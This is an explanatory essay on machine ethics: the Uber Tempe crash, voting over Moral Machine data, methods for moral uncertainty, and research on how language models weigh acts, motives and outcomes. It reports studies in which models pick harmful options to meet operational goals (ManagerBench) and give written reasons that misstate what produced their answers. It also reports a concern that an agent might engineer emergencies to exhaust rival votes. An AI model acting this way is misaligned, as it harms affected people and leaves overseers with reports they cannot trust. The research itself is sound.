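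Uber's software also put jaywalkers at a disadvantage, though there is no sign that anyone at Uber intended this. It assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design did not consider jaywalkers. Respondents to the Moral Machine survey who chose to sacrifice jaywalkers were making a judgement about responsibility, whereas in Tempe a gap in the software had a similar effect without anyone making that judgement.

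### How long is there to decide?

In Tempe, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back from braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake or swerve violently. The human operator was supposed to step in, but the system gave her no warning when the delay began, and she had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. When the delay ended, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Engineers had therefore decided in advance how to weigh false alarms against a pedestrian's life.

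Explicit ethical reasoning would take time as well. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program took about half a second to run its means test on the switch case. In that time, a car travelling at 44 miles per hour covers nearly ten metres. Roff notes that the decision model she describes can take too long to solve exactly, so engineers use approximations, which do not guarantee the best action.

Designers can avoid some of the delay by working out responses to many situations beforehand and storing them. The car then only has to recognise which situation it is in, and inspectors can test the stored responses before the car goes on the road. But this works only for situations the designers have thought of, and Uber's designers had not planned for someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

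Another approach is to keep the car out of situations it handles badly. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let its cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim remedy, according to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather restrictions on where and when the cars could operate and updated their maps. School districts in Austin and Atlanta also asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were arriving at or leaving school. A company can follow that rule using only a clock and a calendar, without relying on its cars to recognise every school bus and stop for it.

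Braking by default, as Hölzer recommends, also requires few facts, because the car only has to detect an obstacle. The main risk is to people in the vehicles behind. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of these collisions may not have followed a sudden stop, but a designer who makes a car quicker to brake for a possible child still has to decide how many false alarms the drivers behind should have to tolerate.

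## Who should set the weights, and on what grounds?

A self-driving car with perfect sensors would still need somebody to tell it how much a traffic violation matters compared with a broken leg. In the rescue robot's formula, the programmer or user picks the weights, and a large enough change in them makes the robot leave the building instead of going further in.

### Designers, users, experts and lawmakers

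Designers set the weights by default, since they have to ship a product and know what it can detect. But they are not neutral. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, point out that a car maker has a financial incentive to put its customers' safety first, while a government may care more about pedestrians and cyclists.

Letting users choose the weights works well when the results affect only them. A woman can decide how persistently a care robot should remind her to take her tablets. But if she sets her car to protect her whatever the harm to others, she also chooses the weights for every cyclist she passes, without their consent.

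One reason to let experts set the weights is that they have thought about the cases for longer and are more likely to notice when two of their answers clash. Cecchini and colleagues object that it is hard to say who counts as an authority on AI ethics. People who dislike the experts' values may also refuse to use the machines, and then nobody would benefit. Experts also disagree on the numbers. In the ADC traffic experiments, philosophers rated drivers lower for breaking a rule, while ethicists who read nearly the same stories rated them higher.

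Laws apply to everyone, and people can challenge them in court or vote out those who passed them. But statutes rarely specify numerical weights, so they are better at excluding some weights than at choosing among the rest. German law, for example, forbids programming a car to weigh lives by age or sex, but it doesn't specify how much risk to a cyclist would justify crossing a solid line.

Some researchers would avoid the problem by keeping machines out of decisions on which people disagree. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* argues that declining to act is also a moral choice, and that a ban on driverless cars would allow any accidents they could have prevented. A car already on the road cannot avoid choosing, because even braking in its lane favours some people over others.

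### From how people judge to how machines should judge

Surveys consult the people who will share the road with the machines, and a machine that judges roughly as they do may be easier to trust. But common opinion can be wrong. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, want aligned systems to reflect valid ethical principles, and a survey cannot show which principles are valid. The ADC model is open to this objection because its support comes from experiments on how people judge.

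Dubljević replied in his 2020 paper that "ought" implies "can", a principle usually credited to Kant. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so facts about human beings bear on what they should do. His example is that men cannot have a duty to give birth in the name of equality. He granted that the gap between "is" and "ought" is a useful defence against bad arguments, such as the claim that women should earn less because they do earn less. Still, he thought there was a presumption in favour of the ADC model, because there is evidence that people judge as it predicts and because it uses intuitions behind three moral theories, so critics would have to show what is wrong with it.

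The principle is sound but gives the model little support. It rules out impossible duties but doesn't select among the possible ones, and people can follow many rules besides the ADC model. The machine's limits also matter here, rather than the driver's. A driver may be unable to compare forty paths in half a second, but if a car can, the driver's limits are no reason to require less of it. Nor is a common pattern of judgement enough to justify the presumption. Most people in the Moral Machine survey spared an executive over a homeless person when they had to choose, but hardly anyone thinks this puts the burden of proof on homeless people to show that they deserve equal protection.

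Dubljević also replies that people who disagree about moral theory often agree in practice, which is true of some questions. Doctors with quite different beliefs can agree that a patient must consent to surgery. But Cecchini and colleagues, who include Dubljević, describe the reverse pattern in AI ethics. Published guidelines converge on principles such as justice and privacy but diverge over what the principles mean and what to do when they conflict. A machine needs weights for such conflicts. Everyone may agree that an act with a good agent, a good deed and good consequences should pass and that its opposite should fail, but any set of positive weights will produce those results.

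### Can researchers filter out the bad intuitions?

Cecchini and colleagues have since proposed a more careful way to turn opinion into design, which they call an intuitionist approach to alignment. They begin with moral intuitions instead of preferences. They define a moral intuition as having moral content, coming quickly and without effort, and being held with considerable confidence. For example, "I'd like a car that protects me" is a preference, while "It would be wrong to run over a pedestrian to avoid damaging my car" is an intuition. They cite evidence that people in many cultures regard cooperative behaviour as good, and infer that asking for moral judgements will draw out solutions that accommodate other people's needs.

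The approach has three steps:

1. Researchers collect intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias.
2. They look for reasons that would justify the intuitions, using moral theory and psychology, and expose those reasons to criticism.
3. Politicians and the public settle the conflicts that remain.

The first step is meant to answer the objection that intuitions can be racist or misinformed, however accurately they are recorded. Cecchini and colleagues call this objection "garbage in, garbage out" and list remedies from psychology. Telling people that a question is controversial reduces overconfidence, and showing them other ways a risky act could have turned out reduces hindsight bias. Pictures of admired members of a group can weaken prejudice against it.

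Some disagreements should remain after all this. Cecchini and colleagues call a conflict between two intuitions reasonable if the intuitions favour opposing cooperative views of an AI application, neither results from bias, and compelling reasons support both. One example is whether to plan for driverless public transport, which serves people who cannot afford a car, or for private cars, which give their owners more freedom. They expect the European Union and the United States to resolve such conflicts differently.

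These remedies work best on errors that everyone recognises as errors. They are harder to apply to the intuition that a car should spare a child before a pensioner, which Cecchini and colleagues mention as a challenge to a professional code that forbids discrimination by age. Whether researchers filter out this intuition depends on whether they see it as prejudice or as a response to the years of life at stake, so they need a moral view before they can apply the filter. Cecchini and colleagues accept that reducing bias assumes some norms, such as respect for human dignity, and argue that no method could avoid this. That is fair, but it means that some of the authority comes from the assumed norms rather than the public's intuitions.

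Confidence isn't much of a safeguard either, since a bigot can stay confident all his life. Even the evidence about cooperation could be used to support favouritism, because people everywhere praise helping one's own group, which is rather like a car always putting its passengers first.

The approach also stops at a short list of defensible views for politicians to choose from. That may be the right place to stop, but an engineer would still have to turn the chosen view into numerical weights. Cecchini argues in *Moral Intuition* that intuitions prompt people to reflect when they are uncertain or in conflict, and that building intuitions into machines is feasible. A machine could copy this reflection by slowing down or calling a person whenever two options scored nearly the same.

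### Learning the weights by vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did produce numbers. They took 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website and built a system that works as follows:

1. Software estimates how much weight each voter gives to 23 features of the outcomes, such as how many characters of each type would die.
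2. The software averages the weights of all the voters.
3. A car facing a dilemma scores each option with the averaged weights and takes the one with the highest score.

Noothigattu and colleagues would have the car use the voting system only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle what to do. This puts law before the vote, much as a lexical rule would.

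Each voter's score for an outcome is a weighted sum of the outcome's features, but in the model voters sometimes pick the lower-scoring outcome. If one outcome scores higher than another by d, the voter picks it with probability Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% when d is 0 and 84% when d is 1.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once the voters' models are averaged, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats voters alike and options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, will accept the top-scoring option as a winner. However, the proof applies to an election among the rankings that the averaged model generates, and the real voters might have chosen differently. Suppose two voters score diverting 1 point above staying and a third scores it 5 points below. The average is −1, so the car stays. An election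 among the three voters' individual models would favour diverting, with about 56% of the vote.

Such mismatches were rare. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged weights picked the same winner as an election among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. This comparison tests the averaging but not the accuracy of the individual models. Voters made about 14 choices each, too few to estimate 23 weights reliably. In a simulation with 20 features, models learned from 30 choices per voter picked the right winner only 74.6% of the time.

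Some of the team collected better data in a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff voted on who should receive donations, many making as many as 100 choices, and the resulting models predicted individual choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Unlike most visitors to the Moral Machine, these voters knew the work and had to live with the results.

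The weighted sum is also open to Kagan's objection to adding up factors. A voter who blames adults but not children for jaywalking cannot express this, because the model uses the same weights for legality whoever is crossing. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the features are contentious. The features include gender and profession but leave out the probability and severity of injury.

### How much say does a minority get?

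In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine the averaging step. They imagine a population of two groups, each of whose members agree, and represent each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. Averaging produces a third arrow between them. The share of disputes the minority wins equals the angle between this average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

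If a 30% minority's arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the averaged arrow is about 23° from the majority's, so the minority wins 23/90, or 26%, of the disputes. If the arrows are 150° apart, it wins only about 13%. The minority therefore wins less than its 30% share, and the shortfall grows the more the two groups disagree.

People may also lie about their weights. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can offset whatever the minority reports by exaggerating in the opposite direction until the average matches the majority's true view. Once neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one person picked at random gives the minority its exact share and leaves no reason to lie,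 but it would let one person with eccentric views decide how every car behaves.

These results depend on simplifying assumptions, and visitors to the Moral Machine clicked on pictures rather than reporting weights. The 2023 paper *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* aims to make the process fairer by learning a model for each country and applying voting rules to the models' outputs. This could help a minority concentrated in one country, but not one spread thinly across all of them.

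A proportional vote can also be unfair, because the people a rule endangers may not be the people with unpopular opinions. If a rule affects only wheelchair users, giving them votes in proportion to their numbers leaves nearly all the power with people it doesn't affect. Voting seems more suitable for choosing among rules that already respect everyone's basic claims.

### When nobody knows which theory is right

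The methods so far treat moral disagreement as a difference of opinion to settle, but it can also be treated as uncertainty about the right answer. LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of a technology that would let more people live, on another planet, with slightly less well-being than people on Earth. This would raise total well-being but lower the average. Someone unsure which of the two to maximise could know every fact about the planet and still not know what to do.

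*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) examines how to make decisions when unsure which moral view is right. *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (Bogosian, 2017) argues that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality because moral philosophers disagree so widely.

The simplest method copies the way a car handles uncertain facts. The designer gives each theory a credence, meaning a degree of belief that it is correct, and the credences add up to 1. To score an act, the machine multiplies the value each theory gives it by that theory's credence and adds the results. A credence differs from a weight in the ADC formula, because someone who is certain that deeds and consequences both matter still needs weights for them but has no uncertainty between theories.

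Suppose a machine is judging whether the hateful controller should divert the tram. It divides its belief among a theory based on counting lives, a theory that killing is wrong, and a theory based mainly on motives. Not diverting the tram has a value of 0 under all three.

| Theory | Credence | Value of diverting | Credence × value | The same, with −20 shrunk to −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts lives | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
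| Condemns killing | 0.35 | −20 | −7 | −1.75 |
| Looks at motives | 0.25 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | | −4 | +1.25 |

With the original values the controller should stay, and with the shrunken ones she should divert. Yet dividing all the second theory's values by four doesn't change how that theory ranks acts, or gambles between acts. The verdict flips when the value of diverting on that theory passes about −8.6, and nothing in the theory determines which side of that line the value should fall on. To settle that, we would need to know how many lives on the first theory are as important as one killing on the second, which neither theory specifies.

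Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, raised the related difficulty that many moral theories reject maximising expected value. Breaking an absolute ban on killing, for example, would need a value of minus infinity, so the ban would decide every case in which it applies, however small the machine's credence in it.

### Votes and bargains between theories

One way to avoid needing an exchange rate is to give each theory a vote weighted by its credence. Staying then beats diverting by 0.6 to 0.4, and shrinking a theory's scale doesn't change the result. But the vote would still be 0.6 to 0.4 if diverting would save a million people, because this method doesn't take the stakes into account.

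Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, looked for something in between and tested it on learning agents in simple grid versions of the trolley cases. Their aim was that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the units of its values. In the method they call variance voting, a theory's vote for an act is

credence × (value of the act − average value of the available acts) / σ

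where σ measures how widely that theory's values typically spread. If we calculate σ from the tram decision alone, each theory's two values become +1 and −1, and the result is the same as a simple vote. Ecoffet and Lehman instead calculate it across all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence when an unusual amount is at stake by its own standards.

Variance voting can also produce compromises. In one of their cases, the agent can push a large man off a bridge, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. With five people in the group, these options are worth −1, −2 and −5 to a utilitarian, and −4, −1 and 0 to a deontologist. The two sets of values have the same variance, so with equal credence in each theory we can add them, which gives −5, −3 and −5. Diverting the trolley has the highest total, so the agent does that, although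 neither theory ranks it first.

A weakness of the method is that adding an option no agent chooses can change its decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. No agent ever pressed it, but in many cases its presence made agents do nothing when they would otherwise have diverted the trolley. The −300 widens the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one death and five becomes almost negligible. In a simplified calculation for a single decision, a machine with 0.6 credence in utilitarianism diverts the trolley when there is no button but does nothing when there is one.

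Their other method, Nash voting, is closer to bargaining. An agent representing each theory gets a budget of votes to use over a series of decisions, and learns to use them where that theory has most to gain. The doomsday button did not affect this method's decisions. But in a single trolley case, both agents used all their votes, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of the stakes, and the compromise option almost never won. When a second case with unknown stakes followed the first, the agents sometimes saved their votes for it. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry that an agent might learn to create emergencies for its rivals to exhaust their budgets.

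Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method without chance or a dictator can guarantee two things at once: that it never picks an option when every voter prefers the same alternative, and that adding a losing option never changes the winner. Variance voting lacks the second guarantee, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting lacks the first.

AI Safety Book's *Moral Uncertainty* suggests that AI systems could simulate a "moral parliament" of important moral views or stakeholders. If its delegates could bargain, one who cared greatly about killing and little about white lies could concede on cases about lying in return for support on tram cases. Each delegate would only have to compare gains and losses within one theory, so nobody would need to convert value between theories. When there is only one decision, delegates have nothing to trade, and the result depends on what happens if talks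 fail. Delegates who prefer that default can refuse to compromise, whether they are the ones who oppose diverting the tram when the default is to stay or the one who counts lives when the default is to divert.

All these methods need someone to supply credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's own beliefs or a survey of those concerned. They also show how to train an agent on many credences, so that its owner can change them later without retraining. The 2021 paper *Computer Says I Don't Know* uses a survey to sort people into a few classes with distinct moral preferences, then uses the classes to represent a machine's uncertainty. But the share of people who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. If 40% of respondents would let a car run down a jaywalker to spare its passenger a bruise, a designer can still be almost certain that they are wrong.

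## Do language models weigh the factors as people do?

If someone asks a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, whether the controller may push a bystander off the footbridge, it gives a verdict and usually some reasons. Nobody has to enter weights, utilities or credences first. The model's developers trained it to continue human writing and then to produce answers people rate highly. They didn't write down a rule for combining aims, acts and outcomes in either step, so anyone who wants to know how much weight the model gives each factor has to infer it from the model's answers.

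### How to infer the weights

A researcher could write all 36 versions of the tram case in the same words, changing only the controller's aim, the means, the number saved and the victim. She would ask the model many times whether the controller may act in each version, and record how often the answer is yes. She would then ask people about the same versions and compare the main effects and interactions in the two sets of answers.

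Suppose she does this for two means and two victims and gets these invented results:

| Share answering yes | Lever, bystander | Lever, saboteur | Push, bystander | Push, saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 90% | 20% | 40% |
| Model | 80% | 80% | 10% | 50% |

In both rows, a push lowers approval by 50 points on average, and making the saboteur the victim raises it by 20. But the saboteur's guilt affects people's answers equally however he dies, while it affects the model's answers only when the controller pushes him. A researcher who compared only the average effects would wrongly conclude that the model weighs the factors as people do.

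This mistake is a real risk. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, cite a comparison, covering 156 psychology and management experiments, that found language models reproduced main effects more reliably than interactions.

Weights also make sense only if the model's choices are consistent. If it treats lying as worse than stealing, and stealing as worse than cruelty, it should treat lying as worse than cruelty, because a score gives each wrong a single number. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested this with one-sentence descriptions of people violating seven moral principles. Of the widely used models it covered, only GPT-5.2 came close to a consistent ranking, and not on every set of descriptions. A researcher can still calculate weights for the others, but no single ranking could produce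 the choices those weights summarise.

*Beyond Personhood* (2024) rejects such tests altogether because they rest on the assumption that a model is a human-like moral agent whose decisions we can study through hypothetical dilemmas. This is a good objection to calling a model "morally mature" because of its test scores, but it matters less if the aim is only to predict what advice the model will give about the saboteur.

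Nobody appears to have published a test of language models that varies agent, act and consequence together. The eight-version stories in *Goodness behind a wheel* would suit such a test. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses a similar design, adding a clause about a consequence, an emotion or a relationship to otherwise matched cases. Most other studies vary only one or two of the factors, so an answer has to combine results from several studies.

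### What earlier models did

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, took 62 stories about moral permissibility and 144 about causation from published psychology papers, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each from people. They classed each story's answers as "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". GPT-4's answers matched people's more often than those of the other models tested, but on only 42% of the moral stories. People were almost evenly split on 29 of the 62, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%. GPT-4 did better on the stories where people clearly leaned one way. Given one story that people approved of and one that they condemned, it would rate the approved one as more permissible about 74% of the time.

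Nie and colleagues also estimated the effect of each factor. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 resembled people in judging harm less permissible when it involved personal force, such as a push. No model clearly judged harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means, the distinction that the doctrine of double effect relies on. However, the moral stories came from four papers and were not designed as one balanced set. If the harm in stories with personal force also tended to be a means, a simple difference between averages would mix the two effects.

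All of these models are now obsolete. Later work has studied the effect of a push again, but there seems to be no equally direct test of whether current models distinguish means from side effects.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found other differences between models and people in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, their first study gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In the moral dilemmas, they had a stronger omission bias, which is a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting. The researchers found the same bias in a second study with 490 participants, but these models, too, have since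 been replaced.

Other researchers gave models the Moral Machine's dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. Takemoto's early study, documented in *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models*, found that models broadly shared people's preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) put similar dilemmas to 19 models in over 100 languages and found that their agreement with human preferences varied considerably by language, so the same model might give different advice about the same accident depending on the language used.

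*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) extended this work to newer models, including some that reason at length before answering. It generated 10,000 dilemmas and measured the effects of nine factors on each model's choices. If mᵢ is the effect of factor i on the model and hᵢ its effect on people, the distance between them is

√Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²

A small distance is not always desirable. A model that matched the original survey's averages but ignored age, social status, fitness and gender, as the German rule requires, would have a distance from people of about 0.63. A model that matched the averages but gave humans and pets equal weight would be closer to people, with a distance of 0.58.

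Models may also differ from the public, and from one another, in how they weigh social traits. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models and found biases involving protected attributes in all of them, though the direction depended on the model and the dilemma. Open-source models showed stronger preferences for marginalised groups, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine website tended to spare people of higher status.

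### Combining acts, motives and outcomes

*CORDA* (2026) changes the act while keeping the numbers fixed. It instructs models to sacrifice one person to save five in four settings: a switch, a push, a lifeboat and an organ transplant. Models followed the instruction more readily for the switch and tended to override it for the transplant, so the kind of act affects their answers, as it does people's. *CORDA* suggests that this may come from safety training, which teaches models to avoid anything that resembles harm, rather than from flexible moral judgement, but the test cannot settle this. Because the test measures how far models obey a utilitarian instruction, it also may not show how much weight they would give the act without one.

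*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gave models the same dilemmas with and without a passage describing the consequences of each choice. Depending on the model, 73% to 97% of decisions stayed the same. This is weak evidence that consequences carry little weight, because a model can often work them out from the dilemma itself. If the story has a tram heading for five people, for example, removing the sentence "five people will die" takes away little information. A better test would change the outcome from good to bad, as the ADC experiments did.

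The best evidence on how current models combine several considerations concerns their judgements of people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, collected 29,134 choices from ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models first chose the morally better of two people, each described by one act. The researchers used these choices to calculate an Elo rating for each of 229 acts. In chess, where Elo ratings come from, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The models then compared people described by two acts each, which gave ratings for 160 combinations.

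Adding the ratings of the two acts predicted the ratings of the combinations fairly well, explaining 73% of the variation, but the errors followed a pattern. The study compared people who had one extreme virtue and one minor wrong with people who had two minor virtues. In the rating guidelines, running into a burning building to save a stranger is an extreme virtue, punching a friend in an argument is a minor wrong, and returning a lost wallet is a minor virtue. The two groups had almost the same average total, 2,119 and 2,120, yet all ten models rated the first group higher, by 35 points on average. Under the usual Elo formula, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons. The effect is small, but it held up in several checks, including one that allowed for a curved relation between the sum and the combined rating.

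Twenty-five participants made ten of the same comparisons as the models. When one of the two people being compared had a much higher total, participants sided with the models 91% of the time. Five comparisons were between someone with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong and someone with two minor virtues. On these, participants sided with the models only 62% of the time, and the margin of error includes an even split. All ten models agreed with each other on each of these five comparisons. If many people consult such models about their friends, they will get the same answer to questions on which the public is divided.

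These results don't show how a model would combine a controller's hatred with a push and five rescues, because both acts belonged to one person's history. Zhang and colleagues also used only one wording of the question. Elo gives everything a rating even if the choices are inconsistent. The sum fit well, which suggests that inconsistency was not a big problem here, perhaps because many comparisons set a clear virtue against a clear wrong.

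On motives, Wu and Dreher compared five models with two groups of 125 and 742 people. The models and the people rated a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The table shows how much reporting changed the ratings on a six-point scale. The human figures come from the smaller group.

| Rating | People | Range across five models |
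|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acts out of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wants to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interested | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wants to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

The models agreed with people that reporting reflects well on the physician. But people did not think she was any keener to help others, and they suspected her more of wanting to hurt a colleague. Every model gave her a kinder motive. In four of the five models, suspected hostility was also less closely linked to the character rating than it was in people. A system that used one of these models to fill in the agent component would therefore tend to add a good motive to any deed the model approved of, and so count the deed twice. The study's GPT-4o and small Llama models are old, and the other three date from around 2025 or earlier.

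Training can also introduce this kind of overlap. Joshua Knobe found that disapproval affects people's judgements of intention, and *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested three small models for the same effect. The models showed little sign of it after their initial training on text, but it was clear after fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to respond helpfully.

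### How much does the wording matter?

The second study by Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, so rephrasing a question could reverse the advice. Asking the question both ways can separate this habit from a real preference for inaction. Suppose a model says yes to "Should the controller pull the lever?" 30% of the time, and yes to "Should the controller leave the lever alone?" 50% of the time. Let t be the percentage of the time it would favour pulling if it had no habit of saying no, and b the number of points that the habit takes off each yes. Then

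t − b = 30 and (100 − t) − b = 50

which gives t = 40 and b = 10. A researcher who asked only the first question would overstate the model's omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (2026) proposes a measure of omission bias meant to be unaffected by framing.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' answers to Moral Machine dilemmas, and concluded that earlier findings from such tests do not stand. This applies to the early Moral Machine results above, though agreement on a strong preference, such as for humans over pets, may be more reliable than a slight preference for women over men.

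Other changes in wording are harder to classify as irrelevant. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that adding emotions such as pride or fear to a situation reversed up to 20% of their verdicts. More capable models shifted less. But a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, because if the controller feels proud as she pushes the man, her pride may be evidence about her character.

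Models can also respond too little to wording. People rate campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much worse than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), models rated the two campaigns as about equally moral. The same models matched human ratings well on 30 published scenarios, but those scenarios or similar ones may have been in their training data. The tram case has the same problem, since trolley problems are widely discussed online. A model could repeat the usual verdict on the footbridge case without responding to the features that make people object.

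Researchers can reply that these are reasons to test models better, by shuffling the options, varying the wording and inventing new stories. An effect that persists across these changes is probably not an accident of phrasing. Asking the model to think harder seems to help less. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that explicit deliberation made verdicts only slightly more stable. In *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), prompts to reason often made models more decisive but increased disagreement between them.

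### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Asking a model for its reasons would be easier than inferring weights from hundreds of answers, but the reasons it gives can be incomplete. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) sorted the reasons models gave in over 600 trolley problems. Advanced models appealed more to duties when the two sides were balanced and more to consequences when they were unequal, which is roughly what Ross would do. However, reasoning written before the answer leaned towards duties, while explanations written afterwards leaned towards consequences, so at least one of them must be an incomplete account of what produced the answer.

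A model and a person may reach the same verdict but give different reasons for it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) includes cases in which someone gives an excuse for neglecting a duty. For example, if a man says he can't return a borrowed ladder because he had soup for lunch, his excuse is irrelevant. Human annotators most often chose "irrelevant", at 37.9%, while leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The models responded to how bad the situation was in general and missed how the excuse related to the duty.

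*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reviews evidence that the written reasoning of models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, can misrepresent what produced their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a similar problem in a newer model, GPT-5.2. In one Moral Machine dilemma with equal numbers on each side, GPT-5.2 chose not to intervene and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. Other models used this explanation to predict its choice in a related case, and all of them were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

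The same paper is more optimistic overall. It found that explanations generally help observers predict a model's behaviour, and it attributes most failures to the difficulty of putting the relevant considerations into words, not to concealment. The benefit varied greatly by subject, though. On the paper's measure of improvement in prediction, explanations scored 42.8% for a diabetes dataset and only 6.0% for the Moral Machine, the lowest of all. For trolley cases, at least, a researcher who wants to know whether the push mattered should change the push to a lever and see whether the answer changes, rather than rely on the model's explanation.

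### Judging a story and acting in one

A model may judge the controller's choice as people do and still choose differently when it operates the lever itself. *ManagerBench* (2025) had models choose between achieving an operational goal and avoiding harm. The models rated the harmfulness of the options much as people did, but many still chose the harmful option because they gave the harm too little weight against the goal.

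A gap between a model's judgements and its actions can be justified. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models assess patients' responsibility for their own illnesses much as people do, but decline to use those assessments when allocating treatment. McMahan's account of liability would support this refusal, because a man who damaged his own liver has not threatened anyone else. A researcher who inferred the factors' weights from the models' judgements of responsibility would mispredict their allocations.

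*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares what models say about someone else's conduct with what they do in the same situation, and traces the difference to post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text. In most of its scenarios, obeying the norm also did less harm, so a model that held back could have done so for either reason. To separate the two, another 264 scenarios include a written rule that requires approval for an action, but waiting for approval would cause someone a loss that the model could prevent by openly breaking the rule. In these scenarios the models still held back, as the rule required, even though breaking it would have done less harm.

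This looks like the lexical rule that puts duties first, but it could equally be a threshold or a heavy weight on the deed. Only scenarios with steadily larger losses would distinguish the three. Claude and GPT models also wrote all of the scenarios and did most of the checking, so scenarios from other models or human writers might have given a different result.

There is also some evidence that models' decisions are consistent with their moral judgements. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models predicted that people would often put loyalty before fairness, but their own decisions followed what they had called morally right. However, these decisions were about written dilemmas, and a model may behave differently when its choices have effects.

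Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, tested something closer to that. Their models chose between gaining something for themselves and sparing another person pain, either once or repeatedly, and in some versions they received the other person's reaction after each choice. The models' decisions changed substantially when they made a series of choices instead of one. The effect of the reactions varied between models and didn't match their effect on people. A model that answers one question about the lever sensibly might therefore choose differently over a shift in the control room, with a report of the injuries after every tram.
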